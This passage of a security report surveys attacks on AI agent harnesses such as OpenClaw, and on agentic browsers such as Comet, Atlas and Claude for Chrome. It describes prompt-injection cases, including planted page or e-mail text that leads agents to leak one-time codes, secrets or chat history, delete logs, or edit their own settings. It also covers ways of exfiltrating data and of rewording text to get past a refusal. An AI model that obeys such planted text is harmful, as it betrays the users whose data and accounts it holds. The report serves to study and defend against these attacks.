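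### One trusted operator

In their May 2026 security guidance, OpenClaw's developers assumed that each gateway would have one trusted operator. By July, their documentation also allowed for a team whose members trust each other. In both versions, people who might attack one another should have separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate accounts or computers.

OpenClaw's gateway uses a label that identifies each conversation to decide where to send a message, but the OpenClaw project warns that the label does not prove that anyone has a right to see the conversation. The agent can also message people outside the current conversation unless the operator configures a restriction. By default, it runs commands on the computer without asking for approval, which the project describes as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself."

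The default is more defensible than it sounds, because people install a personal assistant so they don't have to attend to every step. An approval prompt overnight would go unanswered or delay the job. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through even when they were at the screen.

But the trusted-operator assumption covers only the people who give the agent orders. Even if the owner of the school-e-mail agent is completely trustworthy, the agent still reads mail from people who are not. The maintainers partly accept this in a security advisory reproduced by OSV, a vulnerability database. They write that the model "is not a trusted principal", meaning that the program should not rely on it to use authority properly. With approvals off and no sandbox, though, very little protects the owner's files from this untrusted model.

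### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues also compare agents with operating systems, but they start from an analogy in which the model is the user, rather than from a checklist of mechanisms as Li and colleagues did. The harness corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, skills to programs, the model's input to memory, and timers to the scheduler. They argue that an agent should stay secure when someone has manipulated its model, just as an operating system has to stay secure when a user falls for a phishing e-mail.

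The analogy is useful because it shifts the focus from making the model behave to limiting what it can do. It fits less well when the harmful action and the useful one are the same. A kernel can keep Alice out of Bob's files because Alice never needs them. But an agent's owner wants it to read the inbox and send messages, and an attacker may want it to do the same. Pirch and colleagues concede that some of what agents do remains insecure by design.

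They tested four programs in this family, choosing the one with the most GitHub stars from each of four types:

- OpenClaw itself, in a version from April 2026.
- IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first. It runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox, an environment in which code can reach only what the harness hands it, and limits them to approved web addresses.
- Nanobot, which keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. Its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, but its developers recommend it, so Pirch and colleagues turned it on.
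- NemoClaw, from Nvidia, which leaves OpenClaw unchanged and runs it inside a container, with filters on its network traffic.

The tests assume a fairly weak attacker. He knows the source code and default settings, and he can message the agent through a chat channel or supply something it uses, such as a skill, a file or a website. He has no direct access to the computer. Pirch and colleagues assume that the pairing step, in which the gateway registers who may talk to the agent, works correctly. They also exclude attacks on the web-based control panel.

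They ran 16 attacks on each agent in a virtual machine, which they reset to the same state before every run. A monitor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table gives the number of successes out of the attacks that applied to each agent.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
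|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users, or between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reaching the agent's own code and settings, or secrets on the computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Contacting other people or arbitrary websites | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Deleting logs or evading the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
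| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw. Someone on an approved chat account could make the agent rewrite parts of its own code, print its environment variables or send back a secret from a file in the owner's home folder. The program includes a security audit that looks for dangerous code, but the audit detected one risky function call only when the call's brackets were on the same line.

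Sandboxes made the biggest difference. The other three agents stopped nearly all attacks on their own code and on the computer's secrets. The exceptions came from small mistakes. IronClaw let the agent change its own settings file, and NemoClaw let it extract its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

IronClaw and Nanobot were each vulnerable to seven attacks, but four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw because it lacks the features they target. Nanobot therefore resisted a slightly larger share of the applicable attacks than IronClaw, which was built for security. It did so only after the testers turned on a sandbox that most users would have to find themselves.

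All four agents failed two of the tests. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and the agent revealed it to a different user who asked for it. In the other, an attacker got the agent to send an unsolicited message to someone else.

Pirch and colleagues suggest that combining the protections already in the four programs would improve security. Their results partly support this, since 10 of the 16 attacks failed against at least one agent. But no agent blocked the other six, which include the two universal failures, running a freshly downloaded program and letting one skill read another's data. For these six, they propose giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, and labeling each piece of text with its source.

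### How much depends on the model

In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone with permission to chat with the agent. On a laptop whose owner is the only approved contact, nobody else could attack the agent this way. OpenClaw's guidance tells people who don't trust each other not to share a gateway, so the leaks between users don't break any promise the developers made. These leaks matter mainly to people who share an agent in a family, team or group chat and haven't read the guidance.

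Planted text could in principle contain the same requests that a malicious contact would make. If the model followed them, the results would be relevant to a single owner too. The study tested this directly in only one attack, in which a file contained an instruction to run a command. The attack worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw in the main experiments, which used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenClaw with two Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5.5, it failed each time.

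The other attacks on OpenClaw also depended heavily on the model. Of the 16, 9 worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 with GPT-5.5. IronClaw's total fell only from 7 to 6 with GPT-5.5. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. This is fair for IronClaw but understates the change in OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 stopped 11 attacks that no code had stopped.

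This offers little reassurance. To save money, the researchers didn't rework the OpenClaw attacks after a refusal, although a real attacker would. In IronClaw, a simple rewording got past Gemini 2.5 Pro's only refusal. The five attacks that still worked with GPT-5.5 included running downloaded code and deleting a log, which people also ask computers to do for ordinary reasons, so a model may have no visible reason to refuse.

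ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports that new installations using OpenAI now run on GPT-5.6 models by default, while local ones use Google's Gemma 4 if the computer has enough memory. Installations on the stronger models probably resist more attacks than the Qwen results suggest. An owner who picks a small local model for privacy may unknowingly give up some of that resistance.

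### Skills

A skill is a folder with a text file that describes how to do some kind of task, and sometimes programs to go with it. Pirch and colleagues point out that the text is only guidance for the model, not the fixed procedure people tend to assume. The model may produce different tool calls from the same skill on different days, so someone reviewing a skill before installing it can't work out exactly what it will do.

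A skill's author can put ordinary malware in the bundled program, or write instructions in the skill's text that lead the agent to do the damage with its own tools. A virus scanner is suited to finding the malware, but the instructions may be plain English with no suspicious code.

Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, according to Pirch and colleagues. In February 2026 VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious ones for OpenClaw. Cisco's AI security researchers tested a single third-party skill and found that it sent data out and carried a prompt injection, without the user noticing. They also criticised the skill repository for not vetting submissions properly. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, ran an experiment on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill repository, and Krebs on Security describes it as a demonstration of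 how easily someone could mount a supply-chain attack there. (In a supply-chain attack, the victim installs the malicious code as part of something they trust.)

Once installed, a skill can affect the rest of the agent. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, a skill's script overwrote the agent's memory file, and one skill read a secret that another had saved. Both attacks worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. NemoClaw's container didn't prevent them because both skills were inside it. A malicious skill may also replace a trusted tool with its own version, for example by changing where the system looks for programs. The agent then runs the attacker's code when it calls what appears to be the normal tool.

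Phones partly address this with permission systems. Pirch and colleagues suggest that skills should likewise declare the permissions they need, so that a weather skill couldn't read e-mail and a spreadsheet skill couldn't use the shell freely. They found little of this in current agents, and expect the familiar problem of users granting whatever permissions a program requests.

OpenClaw has also been installed without users' consent. In January 2026 an attacker opened an issue, a public bug report, on the GitHub page of the coding assistant Cline. The issue's title contained a hidden instruction for the AI agent that sorted these reports. By exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers. The security firm grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security, compares this to a confused deputy, because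 developers had given authority to Cline, which passed it to an agent they had never evaluated.

### A web page that could reach the local gateway

One of the best-documented flaws in OpenClaw was in its control panel, a web page where the owner manages the agent. Attacks on the panel were out of scope for Pirch and colleagues. The panel connects to the gateway and authenticates with a token, a secret string stored in the browser.

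The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of security flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that a link to the control panel could specify which gateway to connect to. The panel didn't check this address, connected as soon as the page loaded and sent the token along. An attacker could make a link that named his own server and wait for the owner to click it, or trigger the same connection from a malicious website. With the token, he could connect to the real gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the computer.

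The attack worked even when the gateway listened only on the loopback address, a setting many owners would have thought safe. That address accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, but the owner's browser is one of those programs. It made the connection, acting as a confused deputy for whoever had written the page.

This attack used a conventional web flaw, of a kind programmers knew about long before agents, and did not depend on a model misreading anything. The consequences were worse than they would have been in a music player, for example, because the stolen token gave access to an agent that could already run commands and use the owner's accounts.

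The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and reports that the developers fixed it in a release on 30 January, two days before the public CVE entry appeared. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes a related flaw from February, in which one of the agent's tools also accepted a gateway address without sufficient checks, so OpenClaw might connect to a server chosen by someone else.

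Some owners left the control panel open to the internet, so an attacker didn't need a link. O'Reilly found hundreds of such servers in a quick search. He said that in a misconfigured installation, outsiders could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages. They could also alter what the agent showed its owner, for example by filtering out certain messages.

### Counting the flaws

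By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100 CVEs, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones, according to the list that Pirch and colleagues used. Newer counts are much higher but vary. In June, Radical Notion listed 680 and WatchStack's *openclaw* listed 992, while vuln.today's *Openclaw* listed only 551 in July. The trackers may include different related products, since Radical Notion's figure also covers ClawHub and a Windows component.

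A large number of CVEs is weak evidence that a program is unusually insecure, because the count also depends on how many people look for flaws, and a famous open-source project attracts many. Neither Radical Notion nor WatchStack found any OpenClaw flaw in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. That catalogue is incomplete, however, and the government may never learn of a token stolen from a home computer.

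According to Radical Notion, the most common flaws in OpenClaw are missing or incorrect permission checks, requests that trick a server into contacting an address of the attacker's choosing, and file paths that escape the folder they should stay in. All of these are old problems in ordinary software. An always-on agent has many places where they can occur, because each chat channel, tool and web interface needs its own permission checks.

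### The responses

The maintainers have been open about the danger. One of them, who goes by Shadow, warned on Discord that anyone who couldn't understand a command line should not use OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher, Shea-Blymyer, who says that the more access people give these systems, the more fun and interesting they become, but also the more dangerous.

Many of the fixes restrict what the agent can do to itself. In April 2026 the developers replaced a list of settings that the agent could not change with a short list of those it could, such as some prompt and model settings. This is safer because the program now blocks changes to any setting the developers overlooked. The fix applies only to changes made through the gateway, so an agent with an unsandboxed shell may still be able to edit the settings file directly, much as Gemini CLI's agent got around its file tool.

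Version 2.0 went further. TechSpot highlights several security changes: the program masks requests for credentials to keep secrets out of the chat history and the model's input, shows where a plugin comes from before installing it, and cancels an approval if the automation it covered starts to behave differently. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) adds that the installer now stops any setup that would expose OpenClaw to the network without authentication, which addresses the mistake O'Reilly had found.

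The same release made the agent easier to install and share. Setup first scans the computer for AI accounts the owner has already signed in to, including Codex, ChatGPT and Claude. Owners can also let other people into a live session, with rights ranging from reading to taking part directly. The developers state that these controls are not a security boundary.

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing concerns including data leaks and unauthorised deletion. Meanwhile, several local governments were announcing measures to build an industry around it. Microsoft's response was also mixed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing a product based on it.

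The Register, a technology news site, criticised version 2.0 for making OpenClaw accessible to more people without making it secure by default. It objected that the program stores secrets unencrypted on disk and doesn't turn on its sandbox automatically. OpenClaw's *Configuration* confirms that the sandbox is off unless the user enables it. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the agent's tools run directly on the computer when the sandbox is off.

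The developers may have left the sandbox off by default to make OpenClaw easier to set up and use. Once enabled, the standard sandbox has no network connection and no access to the agent's normal workspace. It also needs Docker or similar software, which most people don't have. A new user whose assistant couldn't open a web page would probably conclude that it was broken. Pirch and colleagues argue, however, that security shouldn't depend on the user's expertise, and their tests show the risk of choosing convenience. OpenClaw was the only one of the four agents running without a sandbox, and the only one against which all five attacks on the agent's own code and the computer's secrets succeeded.

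Other projects, including NemoClaw and NanoClaw, put the whole agent in a container from the start. VentureBeat considers NanoClaw a better fit for organisations that want a narrower security boundary. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable running such an agent without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules, but that many people just install it on their laptops.

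A container protects the laptop much better than it protects the user's accounts. An agent that watches an inbox needs access to that inbox wherever it runs, so a planted e-mail could still lead it to leak other e-mails. NemoClaw's network filter stopped its agent from visiting an arbitrary website, but the agent still sent an unsolicited message over Telegram, which the filter had to leave open for the agent's owner.

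## Browser agents and the same-origin policy

A browser agent is built into a browser or added as an extension. It reads pages and may also click, type and open new ones. Users ask it to summarise an article, compare flights or fill in a form. People reach most of their online accounts through a browser. Google Cloud, which promotes Chrome to companies, points out that the browser also holds the context of an employee's workday, including shared tabs and open documents. That context would make the browser valuable to an attacker too.

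The same-origin policy isolates websites from one another in a browser. It was designed with scripts in mind, but a browser agent can carry data from one site to another without running any script.

### A bank tab and a hostile tab

Suppose a user has her bank open in one tab and a recipe site run by a criminal in another. When she logged in, the bank gave her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests so that the bank recognises her. The recipe page contains a script, a program that runs inside the page. If nothing prevented it, the script could load the bank's page with her cookie attached and copy her balance.

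The same-origin policy, which a University of Washington news article dates to 1995, lets a script read another page's data only if the two pages have the same origin. Pages have the same origin if their addresses share a scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. The http and https versions of one page therefore have different origins. A script on a recipe site can't read data from a bank's page because the two sites have different host names.

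The policy also applies within a single page. Many pages contain an iframe, an embedded frame that shows content from another site, such as an advertisement or a map. The user sees content from both sites together, but neither site's scripts can read the other's content unless the sites explicitly allow it.

The same-origin policy does not restrict what the user herself does. She may copy her account number from the bank's page and paste it into the recipe site, because the browser assumes that she means to. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, base their study on this distinction between transfers that a person authorises and transfers that software makes by itself. A browser agent is software, but it can read and type across sites as freely as the user. If a sentence on the recipe page leads the model to fetch her bank balance and type it into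 a comment box, the recipe site obtains data that the policy would have stopped its scripts from reading. Wang and colleagues describe such text as in effect a "script" for the agent.

The agent does not need both sites open at once. Its chat history keeps what it read earlier, so data from the bank may still be in the model's input when the user moves on to another site. The agent may also be able to load the bank's page itself.

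Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates that last route. The security firm doesn't name the browsers it attacked, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. In the test, the user asked the agent to summarise a page that the attacker controlled. Text on that page led the agent to load a service where the user was logged in, find her name there and open a new address containing it. The browser attached her cookies to the agent's request to the service, so the service responded as if she had made the request herself.

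Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which one site makes the browser send a request to another with the user's cookies attached. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because an agent also reads the reply. In cross-site request forgery, the same-origin policy normally stops the attacker's page from reading it, so the attacker can trigger an action on a bank's site but can't see the balance.

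Restricting which sites the agent could contact did not reliably prevent data theft. Trail of Bits put the stolen data into an invented subdomain of an approved website. The computer still had to look up the subdomain, so anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the data. In another test, the agent ran a Google search that combined the data with very unusual words. A website owner can see such searches in Google's reporting tool.

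### The Comet demonstration

The best-known early example is a flaw in Comet, the agentic browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw, and he and Sahib published the finding in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. Brave also makes a browser and was developing similar abilities for its own assistant, Leo.

When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to the model without separating the page's text from the user's instructions. Willison (2025), who quotes this explanation, considered the security holes very large. In a demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit page where an attacker had left a comment containing malicious instructions. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that Comet retrieved a one-time login code from the user's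 Gmail and revealed it to the attacker in Reddit's comment box.

The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from accessing the user's Gmail, but the agent could open it because she was logged in to both sites. Neither site had a flaw of its own, and she had asked the agent only for a summary.

According to ToolsLib, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July and Perplexity issued an incomplete fix two days later. By 13 August the patch seemed to work, but after publishing on 20 August, Brave found that it was still incomplete. Brave recommended that agents check their actions against the user's request, ask before sensitive steps and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later note on the same research, credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

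### Which agents can read across sites

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested how seven other browsers handled the same boundary, which helps show whether Comet's failure was an isolated case. The tests used the latest stable versions on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. Microsoft, which makes one of the seven browsers, partly funded the work through gifts.

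The researchers built small web pages about an invented person named Alice. One page stated that she liked cats, and an iframe inside it, loaded from a different origin, stated that she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the iframe. They put other facts about Alice far down the page, in hidden elements, in another tab, or in content shown only to visitors with a certain cookie.

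They also asked the agents to read and fill in text fields, including a password field that showed only dots. To test basic injection, they told each agent to take whatever actions the page specified. Injection is much easier in this test than in a real attack, because the user has told the agent to obey the page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner counted a behaviour as present if it occurred at least once, and they retried refused requests at least three times in new chats. The table shows the answers that matter most for theft. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice because its results differed in Agent Mode, which lets the agent act on pages.

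| | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads another site's tab | Reads a masked password | Types text when the user asks | Follows typing instructions on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | no | with permission | with permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes, in logged-in mode | yes | yes |
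| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no | yes, in Auto Browse mode | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords | no |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet let their agents read frames from other origins. Their agents can also type into pages, which gives an attacker a way to send out stolen data. Edge's agent could read tabs from several sites without asking, but it did not appear to detect frames. It also couldn't type into pages, so it had no obvious way to pass on what it read.

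A "no" in the table can reflect either a limit in the browser or a refusal by the model. In Firefox, the user clicks a button that sends the outer page's text to a chatbot. The browser leaves out the frame's content, and no wording on a page can change that. Claude for Chrome could type into the page but declined when the instruction came from the page. Because that refusal comes from the model, different wording might get past it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner usually couldn't tell from the outside which cause applied.

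Claude for Chrome is an extension with access to every site rather than part of the browser. Unlike the others, it could also run its own JavaScript inside a page or frame. A script it adds to the bank's page runs with the bank's origin, so the same-origin policy does not block the script from accessing that page.

### The theft on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then combined reading and typing into an attack on Atlas in Agent Mode, using websites of their own:

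1. The user visits the attacker's page.
2. The page loads a sensitive site in an iframe.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads everything, including the frame and an instruction that the attacker has planted in the page.
5. Following the instruction, it types the summary, with the frame's content, into a form on the attacker's page.
6. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the data.

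Against a real bank, this version would usually fail at step 2. Many sensitive sites block other sites from showing them in frames, and browsers often withhold the user's cookies from a framed page, so the frame would show a login screen. The reverse attack is more worrying. An advertisement in a frame on a webmail page could contain the instruction, and the agent would take the private data from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also got the reverse attack to work on Atlas.

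For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers showed only the preconditions for an attack. Each agent could read the frame and type into the page, so a successful injection could have moved data from one to the other. The researchers had no text that made these agents do it, but they hadn't searched hard, since developing injections was not their aim. Even so, once the agent is involved, nothing in the browser's structure keeps the two sites apart in these products, and their separation depends entirely on the model resisting planted text.

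The same combination would let one site act on another, not just read from it, for example by having the agent submit a form there. In a test with Claude for Chrome, an instruction in a frame led the agent to change the surrounding page. Claude first asked the user for confirmation and received it, so the test again showed what the agent can reach, not a working attack.

Chat memory can also carry information between sites more slowly, over the course of a user's browsing. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals that Alice liked, drawing on pages from different sites. If a user visits a fake bank site, the agent may recognise it as fake but still remember its phone number without a clear record of the source. When the user later asks for her bank's number, the agent may give her the one from the fake site.

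All the companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. In every account, Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively and OpenAI declined the report, but the accounts differ on the others. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not answered. According to the University of Washington article, Perplexity declined and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The web page that Roesner and Kohlbrenner maintain for the study lists Firefox as both declining and never replying, and omits Perplexity. One "Firefox" there should probably be "Perplexity".

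OpenAI's reason was that the researchers lacked a full end-to-end injection, which is accurate because their planted instruction was simplified. But by that reasoning, the injection is the only flaw worth reporting, whereas the study examined what still protects the user after an injection succeeds.

### How often data crosses

Wang and colleagues supplied many of the missing injections in SOPBench, a benchmark built around an ordinary sequence of browsing tasks. A user first has the agent do something on a page with private data, such as an airline account. In the same session, she then moves to a second site and gives the agent a harmless task, such as replying to a post. An attacker has planted text on the second page asking for the airline data. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the requested data into the second page.

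Wang and colleagues tested 50 combinations, pairing 10 kinds of private page, including banking, e-mail and pharmacy, with 5 kinds of destination (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). Most of the pages were imitations generated by a language model, so no real data was at risk. They ran each combination 100 times in three open-source systems, but only three times in Comet and Atlas, because those needed manual work.

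The combined violation rate for those runs was 66% for Atlas (99 of 150), which used GPT-5.5, and between about 61% and 67% for Comet, depending on which of three models it used. These attacks used handwritten text meant to look natural on the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found only a precondition for an attack on Comet. A few months later there was a working attack, though it took the data from chat history rather than from a frame.

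Atlas gave up the data in 29 of 30 runs when the destination was Google Forms, but in only 12 of 30 when it was GitHub. In the benchmark, an attacker writes the whole form but only a comment or an issue on GitHub. Filling in a form that asks for personal details also looks much like a normal task, so the agent may find it harder to recognise the request as an attack.

Attackers can improve on handwritten text. Wang and colleagues had a second model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, test each version and keep the best. This raised the success rate from 42% to 84% in one case, where the attack leaked airline data to Reddit through a research agent called SeeAct. They did not try it on Comet or Atlas, so a patient attacker might achieve higher rates on those two than those reported.

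Data also crossed between origins without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another origin and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page into a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the frame's data into the box 100% of the time. The user's request for the whole page makes this result less serious. Wang and colleagues found no violations when the two sites were on separate pages and nobody had planted text.

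These results come from a benchmark designed to provoke leaks. It measures how often an agent leaks private data that is already in its history to an attacker who knows what to ask for. An attacker who plants text on a public page depends on a reader who uses an agent, has recently shown it something valuable and keeps the same session open.

### Labelling data by origin

A script has one origin, and the browser can check it. The text an agent types may combine several sites, or be a summary that appears on none of them. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, an addition to BrowserOS that tries to keep track:

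1. When the agent reads a page, the browser stores the text with the page's origin as a label.
2. When the model writes something new, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used, and the new text inherits their labels. An average calculated from three bank payments would carry the bank's label even though the number appears on no page.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
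4. If any label differs, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

Step 2 is the difficult part. The browser could skip this step by giving every new text the labels of all pages in the history, but then a user who checked her bank in the morning would get a warning for every comment she posted in the afternoon.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many of them as before. The additional model calls cost money. Labels assigned by GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 had an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1 with those of human annotators. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so the method may not suit cheap or local models.

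SOPGuard counts a transfer as authorised once the user clicks "Approve", so the figure of zero shows that the prompt appears whenever it should, not how users would respond. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, most testers approved a dangerous command. A warning that names two websites may be easier to judge than a shell command, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

SOPGuard also relies on the model to trace its own sources after reading the attacker's text. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, but this design gives the attacker a way to try tampering with it. Wang and colleagues tested this with planted text that told the model to attribute everything to the current page. The violation rate rose only slightly, partly because the text had to mislead the model about both the task and the labels. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The check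 runs when the agent types into a page, but Trail of Bits leaked data by having the agent open an address, so a complete version would have to cover both.

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that needs no judgement from the model. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent may contact any origin. If it has one entry, the agent may contact only that origin, and if it has two or more, the agent may make no further requests. An attacker can't get around the rule with persuasive text, because the rule doesn't depend on what the text means. But the agent could no longer compare prices at two shops and order from the cheaper one, which is one of the first things people ask such agents to do.

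### The browser makers' defences

Google has described its approach in the most detail. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers and notes that it can appear in malicious sites, frames and user reviews. To counter cross-site theft, Chrome keeps an Agent Origin Set for each task, which lists the origins the agent may read and those where it may also act. Google, quoted in TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features*, says the browser can avoid sending data from origins outside the readable list to the model.

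Restricting which origins' data reaches the model is promising, since a model cannot leak data it never received. How well this works depends on who writes the lists of allowed origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant to a task, or whether hostile text could influence the decision. In their tests, about two months after Google's announcement, Gemini still read frames from other origins. Chrome may not yet have applied the lists to that feature, or it may have counted everything on the page as relevant. Some tasks also need two sensitive sites. If the user asks the agent to find an order number in her e-mail and enter it on a shop's page, both sites have to be on the lists, and text planted in either could cause the agent to move data between them.

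Chrome also uses a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so planted text can't reach it directly. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that the critic can veto an action, and the agent must then make a new plan or hand control back to the user. This should work well when the user asks for a recipe and the agent tries to open a bank's website. It is less suited to the SOPBench attacks, in which the user asked for a comment and the attacker changed only its content. The critic could detect that change only if the description included the comment's text.

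Some products block the agent from sensitive sites. Anthropic, for example, blocks Claude for Chrome from certain categories, such as banking. Such a block doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it protects only the sites on the list. The Comet theft involved webmail and a discussion forum, which vendors are unlikely to block because few customers would want an assistant that couldn't use either.

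Browsing without the user's cookies is a stronger protection. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that is not logged in to anything. Atlas offers a version of this in Agent Mode, which can load pages without the user's logins. A logged-out agent gives an attacker little to steal, but it also can't check an order or answer an e-mail. People therefore have a reason to switch to the logged-in mode, and Atlas keeps that setting once they do.

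Confirmation prompts address some of the remaining risk. According to Particle News' *Google details layered Chrome safeguards for Gemini's agentic browsing*, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits banking or medical sites, signs in with the password manager, buys something or sends a message. These are sensible places to ask, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research showing that people often miss browser warnings and tire of permission requests.

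The PleaseFix demonstrations used e-mails, social media posts, calendar invitations and web pages to redirect Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension. According to PointGuard AI's summary, *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, the attacks crossed between logged-in tabs and reached e-mail, files, accounts and services running on the user's own computer, and approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack chain. PointGuard AI sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the topic. If its summary is right, the preconditions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in Claude for Chrome have also led to working attacks.

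Filters that look for planted text have not solved the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 500 pages with injections and 500 clean ones, divided equally among the five kinds of destination. None of the detectors had both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate. WARD missed at most 2% of the attacks on any kind of page but raised a false alarm on 26% to 47% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe raised fewer false alarms on some sites but missed 41% to 64% of the attacks.

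The remaining defense is the model's training. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude, Comet and Gemini declined to follow the crude instructions on the page, though Claude for Chrome and Comet had been able to type the same text when the user asked directly. So training stops simple attacks, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner expect the arms race between attacks and defenses to continue. They cite a December 2025 TechCrunch report in which OpenAI acknowledged that AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection.

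### Attacks that stay within one site

Even a perfect same-origin rule for agents would leave some thefts possible. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked her agent to summarise her messages. The agent followed the instructions in the message and collected contact names and snippets of other conversations. The attacker's message and the private ones both came from Instagram, so they had the same origin. Blocking requests to outside addresses would have removed one way to send the data out, but an agent that can type could have sent it through the Instagram chat. The same applies to any site that shows one user's text to another, including Slack, LinkedIn and GitHub.

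Conventional websites solve the corresponding problem by recognising and disabling scripts in a user's message. This doesn't work for browser agents because the planted instruction is in ordinary language, as it was in the hostile contract.

Attackers can also deceive an agent as they deceive people, with false warnings, misleading buttons or attractive offers. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) attributes this risk to the agent relying on unverified page content to decide what to do next. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* extends the list to 20 attacks, drawn from older web crime and research on language models. The paper implements 18 and tests 14 for generality, and these worked on four major models from several companies. It finds that 10 known web threats can return, often in a stronger form, because the agent cannot tell a step in its task from a trap. An origin check does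 little when a page tricks the agent into entering the user's details in a form that appears to be part of its task.

It is hard to judge how far any of these results apply to a particular product. *Harness Matters* (2026) criticises research on web agents as fragmented and often tied to specific agents, and Chrome gained the ability to type into pages during Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. Successful demonstrations also do not show how many users have lost data. PointGuard AI notes that the PleaseFix research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

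In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their web page, they instead advise caution and distinguish between products. They warn most strongly about Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts, and rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer. Firefox was the safest browser in their tests, and its agent could do the least.

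## Local tool servers and desktop extensions

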